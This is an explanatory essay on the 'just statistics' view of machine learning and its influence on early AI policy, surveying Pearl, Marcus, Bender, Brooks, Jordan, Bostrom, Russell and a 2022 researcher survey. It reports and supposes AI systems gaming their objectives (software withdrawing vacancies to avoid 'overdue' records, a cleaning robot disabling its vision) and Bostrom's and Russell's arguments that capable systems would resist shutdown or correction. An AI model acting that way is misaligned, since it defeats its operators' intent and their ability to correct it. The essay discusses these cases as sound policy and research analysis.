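# "Just statistics": how deflationary views of machine learning shaped early AI policy, and how they aged

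## What does it mean to call machine learning "just statistics"?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which engineers let a program adjust the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model fits a body of data, instead of writing rules by hand. Many advances in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2010 rely on it. Between roughly 2016 and 2022, many governments and their advisers described the technique as statistical pattern-finding without understanding, and held that policy should treat it that way. This position is the deflationary view, summed up in the slogan "just statistics".

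The view that machine learning is "just statistics" may have shaped what early AI policy covered. Regulators gave a lot of attention to bias, meaning systematic disadvantage to a group of people in a system's outputs. They gave much less to autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions its operators did not intend or cannot stop. The view would explain this difference fairly well, since a statistical tool can obviously be biased and it is hard to imagine one getting out of control. But officials may also have set their priorities for other reasons and adopted the slogan afterwards. Deciding between these explanations requires working out what people assert when they use the slogan, which is usually more than one thing.

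### How training works

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gives the example of an online service that wants to detect fraudulent logins. The service has a record of past logins and knows which ones were fraudulent. Its engineers split the record into a training set and a test set. They choose a model, which is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the facts of a login into a score. They also choose an objective function, which grades any setting of the parameters by how closely the scores match the known answers, often with some credit for simpler rules. Training is the search for settings that earn a good grade. The engineers then run the model on the test set, which was not used in training, to see whether it works on new cases.

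In one common version, the search is for parameters θ that make the sum of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))² small, where xᵢ is the information about case i, yᵢ is the right answer and f is the model. If f is a straight line with two parameters, this is the regression that students learn in an introductory statistics course. If f is a neural network, there may be many millions of parameters, and nobody can try all the combinations. So the training program works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, moves them all a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. A large language model is a neural network that learns in this way from very large amounts of text, usually with further training to follow instructions. In the training on text, xᵢ is a stretch of text and yᵢ is the piece that came next. This training uses a different error measure, which is large when the model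 gave yᵢ a low probability.

"Statistical" is the right word for all this, because the parameters are estimates from a sample and the test set measures how well those estimates carry over to cases outside that sample. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville) calls machine learning "essentially a form of applied statistics", and the University of Toronto's *Machine Learning Basics* (2018), a set of lecture slides for statistics students, repeats the line. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) points out that statisticians developed several of the field's standard methods, and that backpropagation, the procedure for working out those slight changes, is closely related to the older technique of nonlinear least squares.

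The word "statistics" is broad, though. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) notes that it covers purely predictive algorithms, including neural networks, as well as the inferential statistics of surveys and clinical trials. Someone who hears "statistics" and thinks of averages and confidence intervals will misjudge what a fitted function with millions of parameters can do.

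### Four claims in one slogan

People who say "just statistics" in a policy discussion tend to mean some or all of the following:

- **Descriptive:** the method is statistical inference from data.
- **Cognitive:** a system built this way understands nothing.
- **Predictive:** its abilities will therefore stay narrow for a long time.
- **Political:** policy should therefore deal with present uses and leave autonomy risk aside.

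The descriptive claim is true. Each of the others needs an extra premise to follow from the one before it, and the real disagreements are about those premises.

Concluding that a system "understands nothing" because "it is statistical inference" requires assuming that fitting data cannot produce understanding. How plausible that is depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean reliable performance. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a domain by a set of questions, and counts a system as understanding the domain if it can answer them satisfactorily. We have to test a system to find out whether it understands in this sense, because its training method doesn't settle the question. Understanding can also mean having an internal structure that tracks how the subject works, which researchers can look for too. Or it can mean a grasp of meaning, and there is a serious argument that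 fitting data cannot produce that. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models learn from text without ever sharing thoughts with a listener, so we supply any meaning we find in their output. If speakers acquire meaning only by modelling what other speakers intend, then coherent text, however good, is no evidence that a language model has it.

A more casual version skips this argument and assumes that the statistical description rules out the mental one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that this works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the statistical one is better. Competition is hard to establish, because we can explain a person's behaviour both by neurons firing and by what the person believes, and few people think the first explanation rules out the second.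 Nor is the statistical explanation always better. "It multiplies matrices" fits any output, whereas "it can work out what other people believe" predicts success on further tasks and can turn out wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that a statistical explanation sometimes undermines a mental one. If a language model reports feelings, its training on human reports of feelings plausibly explains why, even if the model has none.

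*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot model some mental capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations or next-word predictions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that this reduction has no natural stopping point, since similar reasoning would imply that a language model is only a number cruncher and not even a word predictor.

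Deflationists can make a better case for the cognitive claim by pointing to models' failures than by starting from the training method. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers, and a model that answers a question correctly but fails when someone rewords it raises the same suspicion. This form of argument is sound, but single failures are weak evidence. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", usually because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Evidence of this kind also goes out of date with each new model.

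Reaching the predictive claim takes two more premises: that broad ability requires understanding, and that nobody will soon find a way to supply what is missing. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as translation or image recognition. General AI (AGI) would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The philosopher John Searle defined the older terms "weak" and "strong" AI in 1980, using "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Policy documents later used "strong AI" for a system with general abilities. Whether a system has a mind is a separate question from how many tasks it can do, and using one term for both leads readers to assume that a system without a mind must be narrow.

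"Understanding" can shift in meaning in the same way. The best argument that statistical systems lack understanding concerns the grasp of meaning, but it is far from clear that a system needs to grasp meaning, in that sense, to write working software or plan a delivery route. Those tasks do require reliable performance, but if that is what understanding means, then saying a system lacks it only describes what the system cannot do yet and gives no basis for a forecast. In 2016, a forecast could rest on the engineering record. Decades of attempts to stretch narrow systems into general ones had made little headway, and each application seemed to need its own methods. That was decent evidence, and "it's only statistics" added little to it. Next-word prediction is a statistical objective, yet it is very broad, because it includes finishing both sums and syllogisms.

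The political claim assumes that only general AI could act harmfully outside its operators' control. It also assumes that waiting is safe, either because warning will come in time or because measures against present harms would also work against later ones. The White House report took the second view of waiting, arguing that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified. Someone who believes general AI is thirty years off could still reject the political claim, for instance because the rules might take that long to build, and someone who expects general AI soon could still want regulators to start with present harms.

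### A hiring model, with and without a loop

A made-up example shows why bias is so easy to explain in statistical terms. An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all equally qualified. Managers hired 600 from group A and 300 from group B. The employer trains a model on these records to predict whether managers would hire a given applicant.

Since qualifications don't differ, group is the only useful information in the data. For group A, a score of p gives an average squared error of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is smallest at p = 0.6. For group B, the best score is 0.3. The average error over both groups is then 0.225. Giving everybody a score of 0.45 would raise the average error to 0.2475, so training moves the parameters away from equal treatment. Deleting the group column may not help if a postcode or a hobby gives the same information.

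If the employer invites applicants in proportion to their scores, it invites 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. If it invites everyone who scores above 0.5, it invites all of group A and nobody from group B. A seemingly neutral cut-off can therefore create a much larger disparity than the managers did.

US employment law has had a benchmark for this. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces the rules against discrimination at work, has generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8 in the example, the employer would have to select at least 48% of group B. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Hiring six out of ten applicants from one group and three out of ten from another gives the same ratio of 0.5, but with so few people the gap could easily be chance. An employer can also defend a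 procedure by showing that it predicts job performance, but this model predicts what managers used to do. The benchmark may be withdrawn. The Justice Department has declared the agency's guidelines on unequal outcomes unconstitutional, and Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported that the EEOC had proposed rescinding the framework that contains the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda put the effective date in January 2027.

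Whatever happens to the legal threshold, anyone with the model's outputs and a list of group memberships can compute the ratio without a theory of what the model understands. Bias can also appear where no past decision was biased. The White House report borrows an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a model that detects false names learns to treat a unique first name as suspicious. The model will then flag members of a small ethnic group with its own naming customs more often, because there are fewer of them.

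The hiring model poses no autonomy risk because it only takes in an application and outputs a number. It does not choose between actions, and any harm occurs through a person or rule that uses the number.

Now suppose the employer trains another model in the same way, on records of past vacancies, and uses it to choose what to do. For each open vacancy, the software lists the available actions, and the model predicts the chance that the vacancy will not be overdue at the end of the month after each one. Readvertising scores 0.70, phoning the shortlisted candidates scores 0.74, and marking the vacancy as withdrawn scores 0.97, because withdrawn vacancies are hardly ever recorded as overdue. The software carries out the action with the highest score, so it withdraws each vacancy, records the result and goes on to the next decision.

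Every prediction in that story is accurate, and the model is as statistical as before, but its outputs now change the world and therefore its later inputs, which may drift away from anything in the training data. Choosing the highest score also favors actions that do well on what the employer measured, even where that differs from what the employer wanted. Small error rates add up too. If each step has an independent 2% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in fifty steps is about 64%. A table of selection rates by group would show none of these problems, though the software could also be biased, for instance in whom it phones.

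The assumption that only general AI brings autonomy risk is at best half right. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that earns reward when it detects no mess and might therefore disable its own vision. The robot is narrow AI, but it would be doing something its operators did not intend. But the personnel office can switch its software off once somebody notices a problem, and a defender of the deflationary view can fairly say that a system nobody can stop would need far more ability than this. The dispute is then about how much ability, and how much access to other systems, people will give the software in such loops.

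Milder feedback loops were already running on a huge scale. *Governing AI* (Zysman and Nitzberg, 2020), whose abstract moves from statistical inference to narrow-AI policy, describes a video recommender that is designed to hold its users' interest and can end up changing what interests them.

A language model can also operate in a loop if software treats some of its output as commands, runs them and feeds the results back as new text. An AI system that pursues a task over many steps in this way is called an agent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate account of the mechanism, but not as the whole account. One of its examples is GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to genetics databases without changing the underlying predictor. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored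 between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Two reasons to deflate

People called machine learning "just statistics" for different reasons, and those reasons have aged differently. Many engineers and statisticians were being modest about their tools. They knew that systems that looked impressive in demonstrations often failed in use, and they said "it's only statistics" to warn buyers. Friedrich and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition pilot at a Berlin railway station, where a false acceptance rate of 0.67% meant that the system wrongly flagged about one in 150 passers-by as a violent offender. This kind of modesty is a judgement about what systems can do, so better systems can prove it wrong.

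Social critics were more concerned with responsibility. If an algorithm "decides" who gets a loan, the bank can blame the algorithm, and calling the algorithm statistics draws attention back to the bank. Zysman and Nitzberg similarly wrote that governing AI is, for now, about managing the people who create and deploy it. This claim about who should answer for harm doesn't depend on the systems being weak or mindless. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline suggested that the chatbot might be responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that and held the airline liable, and it would have had no reason to rule differently if the chatbot had been far more capable.

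The two motives lead to the same sentence, so its presence in a policy document doesn't show which motive the writers had. The difference matters most for autonomy risk. Someone who set that risk aside only out of modesty should change their mind when systems start to act competently over many steps. A critic concerned with responsibility can still correctly insist that the operator is liable, but being liable doesn't give the operator a way to keep the system under control.

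## Who held this view before 2022, and who disputed it?

The best-known arguments for the deflationary view came from people who had spent their careers in AI or neighbouring fields. They thought AI was overhyped, and most wanted researchers to try something other than ever-larger neural networks. They all described machine learning as statistical inference from data and thought the systems of the time lacked understanding in one sense or another. Far fewer forecast that AI would stay narrow for a long time, and fewer still advised setting autonomy risk aside.

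### What curve fitting cannot answer

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the work in the 1980s that let machines reason with probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) said he had since become one of the field's sharpest critics. He complained that machine learning had not moved beyond probabilities.

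*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorted questions into three levels. Questions of association ask what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is likely to buy floss. Pearl writes the answer as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. Questions of intervention ask what happens if we act, for example by doubling a price, and Pearl writes the answer as P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened under different circumstances, such as what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given what he earns now. Pearl's central claim is that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from lower levels.

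For example, in a hypothetical hospital, half the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it, and among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. So the drug adds ten percentage points in both groups. But most of the patients who take it are severe cases, so the overall recovery rate is 58% with the drug (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%) and 72% without it (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%).

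A model that predicts recovery only from whether patients took the drug will learn 58% and 72%. Those numbers are correct as associations but a terrible guide to whether the hospital should give everybody the drug. For that we need Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of severity z, which weights each severity group by its share of all patients. It gives 70% with the drug and 60% without. More records would only make the 58% and 72% more precise. Adding a severity column isn't enough either, because somebody has to know that severity influenced the treatment. If the column instead recorded a complication that the drug causes, the raw 58% and 72% could be the right answer, even with identical data in the table.

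Pearl put deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". He concluded that human-level AI could not emerge solely from systems that learn without a model of reality. His position supports the descriptive claim and the version of the cognitive claim that defines understanding as having an internal model of how the subject works. It supports the predictive claim only for systems that just fit data. Pearl was optimistic about AI overall and, according to Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, called causal reasoning "the route" to general AI.

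He drew no conclusion about autonomy risk. One of his examples complicates the idea that bias is a simple statistical matter. His list of causal questions includes whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination. A ratio of selection rates measures the gap between two groups, but explaining the gap requires a causal model.

Pearl's mathematical limits apply to passive observation, and there are at least two ways around them. A system can gather data about interventions by acting and recording what happens, as children do when they play with things, an example Pearl himself gives. A system can also learn from text, where people write down what they have learned from experiments. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs couldn't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise. A program given only the times of crowing and sunrise can't, but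 one that learns from books can pick up the answer from somebody who knew it. Pearl's three levels don't settle whether such a program could then reason well about unfamiliar causes, which is an empirical question.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, relied more on engineering results than on theory. His *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten problems with the technique, including how much data it needs, how hard it is to see how a network reaches its answers, and how hard it is to combine with existing knowledge. He called deep learning "just a statistical technique" and pointed out that all such techniques suffer when their assumptions fail. He worried most about the assumption that new cases will resemble the training data.

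He had been making this point since at least 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for instance. A person would have seen the rule at once, but even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had no examples of how to copy a final 1.

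Marcus thought that modern systems failed in much the same way. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games, including Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A popular video described the system as realising that tunnelling through the wall was the best strategy. Researchers at the startup Vicarious tested a more efficient successor, and it failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Image classifiers had a related weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Researchers had got software to mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Marcus noted that four years after the first reports of this weakness, nobody had found a robust fix.

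Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that the same trick worked on text. They tested sixteen models that answered questions about a paragraph, and added a distracting sentence to the paragraphs. One paragraph named John Elway as the winning quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence was about a fictional quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

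The clearest demonstration concerned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested it on a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right answer is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong answer is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 80% for people with no training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao because the task seems to require knowledge about monopolies and search engines that BERT had not been given.

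Niven and Kao therefore hid the claim and the reason. BERT still scored 71% with only the two candidate statements, because their wording often indicated which one was correct. The word "not" appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. Other common words also helped. Restoring the reason added about four points and restoring the claim added about two, which accounts for all of BERT's 77%. They then added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each word in the candidate statements appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

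Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which is hard to dispute for that model on that test. The experiment is good evidence for the cognitive claim in the sense of reliable performance. But it also shows that the test was badly designed, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples. Niven and Kao themselves called BERT a very strong learner, because it relied less on the most obvious cue than simpler models did and picked up subtler ones. A reader in 2019 might therefore have wondered what such a learner would do with more data and no easy cues.

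Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued that impressive scores fool people because they mistake performance for competence. Brooks (2015) drew this distinction in the title of *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, and he returned to it in a longer essay in 2017. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him explaining that when we see a person do something well, we estimate what else they can do. This usually works with people, but it can mislead us about software. Brooks's example was software that captions a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could write that caption could also say whether a Frisbee is edible and roughly how far someone can throw one, while the software could only write captions.

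This is a good reason not to infer general ability from a demonstration, but we should be just as careful about inferring general inability from a failure. Marcus wrote that no healthy human being would mistake a turtle for a rifle. A person who did would probably be confused about much else, but we can't assume the same of software, any more than we can assume the captioning program knows about Frisbees.

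Marcus was fairly careful about how far his evidence went. Nine of his ten headings describe deep learning "thus far". He wanted to combine it with older AI methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he forecast that deep learning alone would not reach general AI. So he supports the descriptive and cognitive claims, and a predictive claim about one method. He hardly discussed policy, apart from an aside that apocalyptic fears seemed, for now, to be science fiction.

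Many insiders shared Marcus's doubts. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer backpropagation, as "deeply suspicious" of it, and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf wrote in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that "the hard problems have not been solved yet". The doubts also had a long history. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared Marcus's list to the survey that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, had made in the first round of the debate. Officials who knew that history had a decent reason to discount the enthusiasts.

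### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical case in a 2020 paper, which won an award at the main conference in computational linguistics. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts the long Twitter argument in 2018 that preceded it. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between a piece of language and something outside language, normally what the speaker intends to communicate. Language models train only on form, the words as marks, and they argued that nobody could learn the relation by seeing just one side of it.

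In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is so good at spotting statistical patterns that it eventually can predict B's reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with praise, as B had to similar messages, and A takes this as a sensible answer. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and it can't work out what to send from past exchanges.

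This story contains two arguments. The first is conceptual and concerns understanding as a grasp of meaning. If meaning is a relation between form and something else, then form alone can't reveal it, however well the octopus does, and no test score could refute that. The second is a prediction about reliable performance, that a system trained on form will fail in situations its text didn't cover. Whether this holds depends heavily on how much text there is. If the islanders had spent years swapping stories about ropes, levers and bears, the octopus might well send islander A something useful while still having no idea what a bear looks like.

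Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, and accepted that a system might learn some meaning if its data also connected words to things such as pictures. They supported the descriptive and cognitive claims and thought text-only training was the wrong route to language understanding, but they didn't forecast how long AI would stay narrow or argue about autonomy risk.

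Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They argued that BERT and its successors did not understand language, relying on Bender and Koller's argument and on experiments like Niven and Kao's. "Haphazardly" seems too strong, since they also noted that the newest models could produce seemingly coherent text over whole paragraphs. They attributed that coherence to the reader.

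"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about the problems with making language models bigger. BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion in 2021. Bender and colleagues began with the environment, citing an estimate that one training procedure, including a search for the best network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They then turned to the training data. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Developers of another data set removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, including pages where gay people used some of those words about themselves.

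Bender and colleagues warned that a model could repeat and amplify stereotypes, produce abuse, or bias the decisions of a classification system that contained it. Extremists could fill recruitment boards with invented supporters, and attackers could extract personal details from the training data. Fluent mistranslations could hurt people, as had already happened when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Bender and colleagues also believed that the models understood nothing, and worried that researchers were wasting effort trying to beat tests of understanding with them.

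The list does not include a model taking harmful actions by itself, which is unsurprising for 2021, when language models mostly produced text for people to read. More interestingly, most of the harms would be just as serious if the models understood every word. The lack of understanding matters mainly to the paper's point about responsibility, that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anybody being accountable for it. The paper therefore supports the descriptive and cognitive claims and the half of the political claim about attending to present harms, but it contains no argument that autonomy risk is remote.

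A dispute at Google made the paper famous before it appeared. In late 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked for an explanation and wrote that without one she would plan her departure. The next day Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work, including work on making models more efficient. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and Google dismissed her in early 2021. Google employees protested, and many people came to associate the phrase "stochastic parrot" with the question of whether AI companies would tolerate criticism of their own products.

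### Two arguments for ignoring the distant future

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made probably the best early case for the political claim in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet". It opens with his pregnant wife's ultrasound. A geneticist saw white spots around the fetus's heart and told the couple that the risk of Down syndrome had gone up to one in 20. They could find out for certain through amniocentesis, but it had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the study linking white spots to Down syndrome was a decade old and had used a lower-resolution machine, so he concluded that the newer machine was probably showing harmless noise. The couple declined the procedure and had a healthy girl.

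Jordan thought that many other parents must have had the same advice that day, and that some healthy fetuses had probably died as a result. Doctors were using a number without keeping track of how it had been produced, an error that can be understood without a theory of machine minds. Jordan wanted a new engineering discipline for large systems that combine data, machines and people, and wrote that the idea of an intelligence in silicon to rival our own "distracts us". *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (Grosz, 2019) picked out his demand that those systems should work as claimed.

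This argument depends only partly on how good AI becomes, because attention is limited and bad medical statistics were already harming people. But a subject is a distraction only if it matters less than the alternative, and Jordan relied on a forecast to make that judgment. He wrote that we were "very far" from building machines that imitate human intelligence. The Institute (2021), a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, quoted him as saying that computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". So he supported the descriptive, predictive and political claims, along with the cognitive claim about systems of the time.

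Brooks supported all four, and was blunter. He wrote in his 2017 essay that mistaken predictions "lead to fear of things that are not going to happen". *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a version of the essay for MIT Technology Review, included among those things AI that has different values from ours and might try to destroy us. He had two main reasons. One was that nobody could explain how today's specialised systems would turn into general ones, which Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarised as a charge that people were making things up. The other was that superintelligent machines would not arrive as a surprise. He argued that weaker and less hostile machines would exist long before anyone built a dangerous one, so people would have time to adapt.

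Brooks thus gave a reason to expect warning in time. This is plausible if progress is slow and early failures are easy to recognise. It is less reassuring if systems improve faster than governments can write rules, or if experts disagree about what the early failures mean.

### The case on the other side

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal, so his argument doesn't require a machine that grasps meaning or has a mind. It starts from the premise that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, a system is usually more likely to reach it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A sufficiently capable system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist correction.

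Brooks's objection had some force here, because Bostrom could not say how anyone would build such a system. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The surveys are weak evidence about dates, but they do show that long timelines were common among people who took the risk seriously. Someone could accept such a timeline and still want to start work early.

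Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued for that in *Human Compatible* (2019). He agreed with much of what the deflationists said about existing systems, and thought that general AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including a real grasp of language and common sense. But he rejected the political claim. Engineers normally give AI a fixed objective, which can miss what they really want, as the hiring software's goal of avoiding overdue vacancies did. A more capable system will find more ways to exploit the difference. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because being off would stop it from fetching the coffee.

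On timing, Russell liked to tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine in 1933, and how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. A deflationist can reply that one lucky breakthrough doesn't give us a probability, and that many other expected inventions never came. That's fair, but Russell needed only the weaker point that experts have sometimes been badly wrong when they were confident something was far off.

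*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had a shorter horizon of about five years. Its 26 authors included people from Oxford, Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and a security think tank. Their argument didn't depend on general AI, because narrow systems could already help attackers write convincing phishing messages in bulk, steer drones or fake a video of a politician. The report is a good reply to anybody who thinks that a tool without understanding can't be very dangerous. It offered less to anyone worried about autonomy risk, because its subject was deliberate misuse by people.

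The evidence that statistical learning would produce broad abilities came instead from research on scaling, meaning training larger models on more data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in 2019 that general methods which exploit more computing power beat hand-built expertise in the long run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the error of language models in predicting text changed as the models grew. With enough data, the error was roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger had about 16% less error. The trend held over several orders of magnitude. It gave a forecast that other people could check, which neither side had offered before. But the forecast covered only prediction error, and nobody knew which abilities a given error would bring.

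OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, provided a partial answer later that year. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. In one test it got every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. It scored 80% on three-digit addition. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Marcus had written two years earlier that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from explicit definitions, but GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition.

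Deflationists could also point to GPT-3's accuracy at addition, which fell to about a quarter with four-digit numbers and below 10% with five-digit numbers. We would not expect this from someone who had fully grasped how to add. In 2020, both sides could reasonably cite GPT-3 as evidence, because it was much more general than the captioning software Brooks had described but still unreliable in the way Marcus had described.

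### What specialists believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put these questions to specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models. Their paper, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), reports answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the sample and many people found the survey through Twitter, so the results are only a rough guide to the field.

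In Michael and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. With a sample of this size, that is indistinguishable from an even split. The question was about possible models, not the ones that existed in 2022, and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two people who expected the same behaviour from a model could give opposite answers. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data, which fits Bender and Koller's view that the problem is training on form alone.

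In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe. If officials mostly listened to experts near home, those in Brussels would have heard more scepticism than those in Washington, though a 2022 survey can't show what anyone advised in 2018.

The predictive claim had more support. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important language problem, given the data and computing power that could exist this century. They had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The statement is extreme, though, and someone could reject it and still expect a lot from larger models. 57% thought that recent large-scale work was a significant step towards general AI, and 58% wanted NLP researchers to make understanding general AI and its risks a significant priority.

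Michael and colleagues also asked whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder wording. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they thought everything an AI system does traces back to human choices about its data, design and deployment.

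## What did policy documents say AI was?

Officials who wrote about AI between 2016 and 2021 could find an expert to support almost any view. Several influential documents from those years describe machine learning as a form of statistics, and several set general AI aside as too remote to matter. But officials rarely set it aside on the grounds that machine learning was just statistics. They usually relied on expert forecasts or simply said that general AI was outside their scope.

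### A statistical process and a broad chasm

In an October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy, called machine learning "a statistical process". It contrasted this with expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules. An expert system tries to copy the principles a specialist uses, whereas machine learning looks for any procedure that works. This comes close to the cognitive claim, since a procedure that works need not resemble anything in a specialist's head. But the council didn't conclude that the systems understood nothing. It thought a model's decisions were hard to explain mainly because the model had so many parameters.

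Earlier in the report, the council had discussed general AI, and its argument there did not depend on machine learning being statistical. It said a "broad chasm" seemed to separate general AI from narrow AI, and it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It based this forecast on the engineering record and a history of excessive optimism. For example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council judged that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the right near-term policies would be much the same whether or not those worries were justified.

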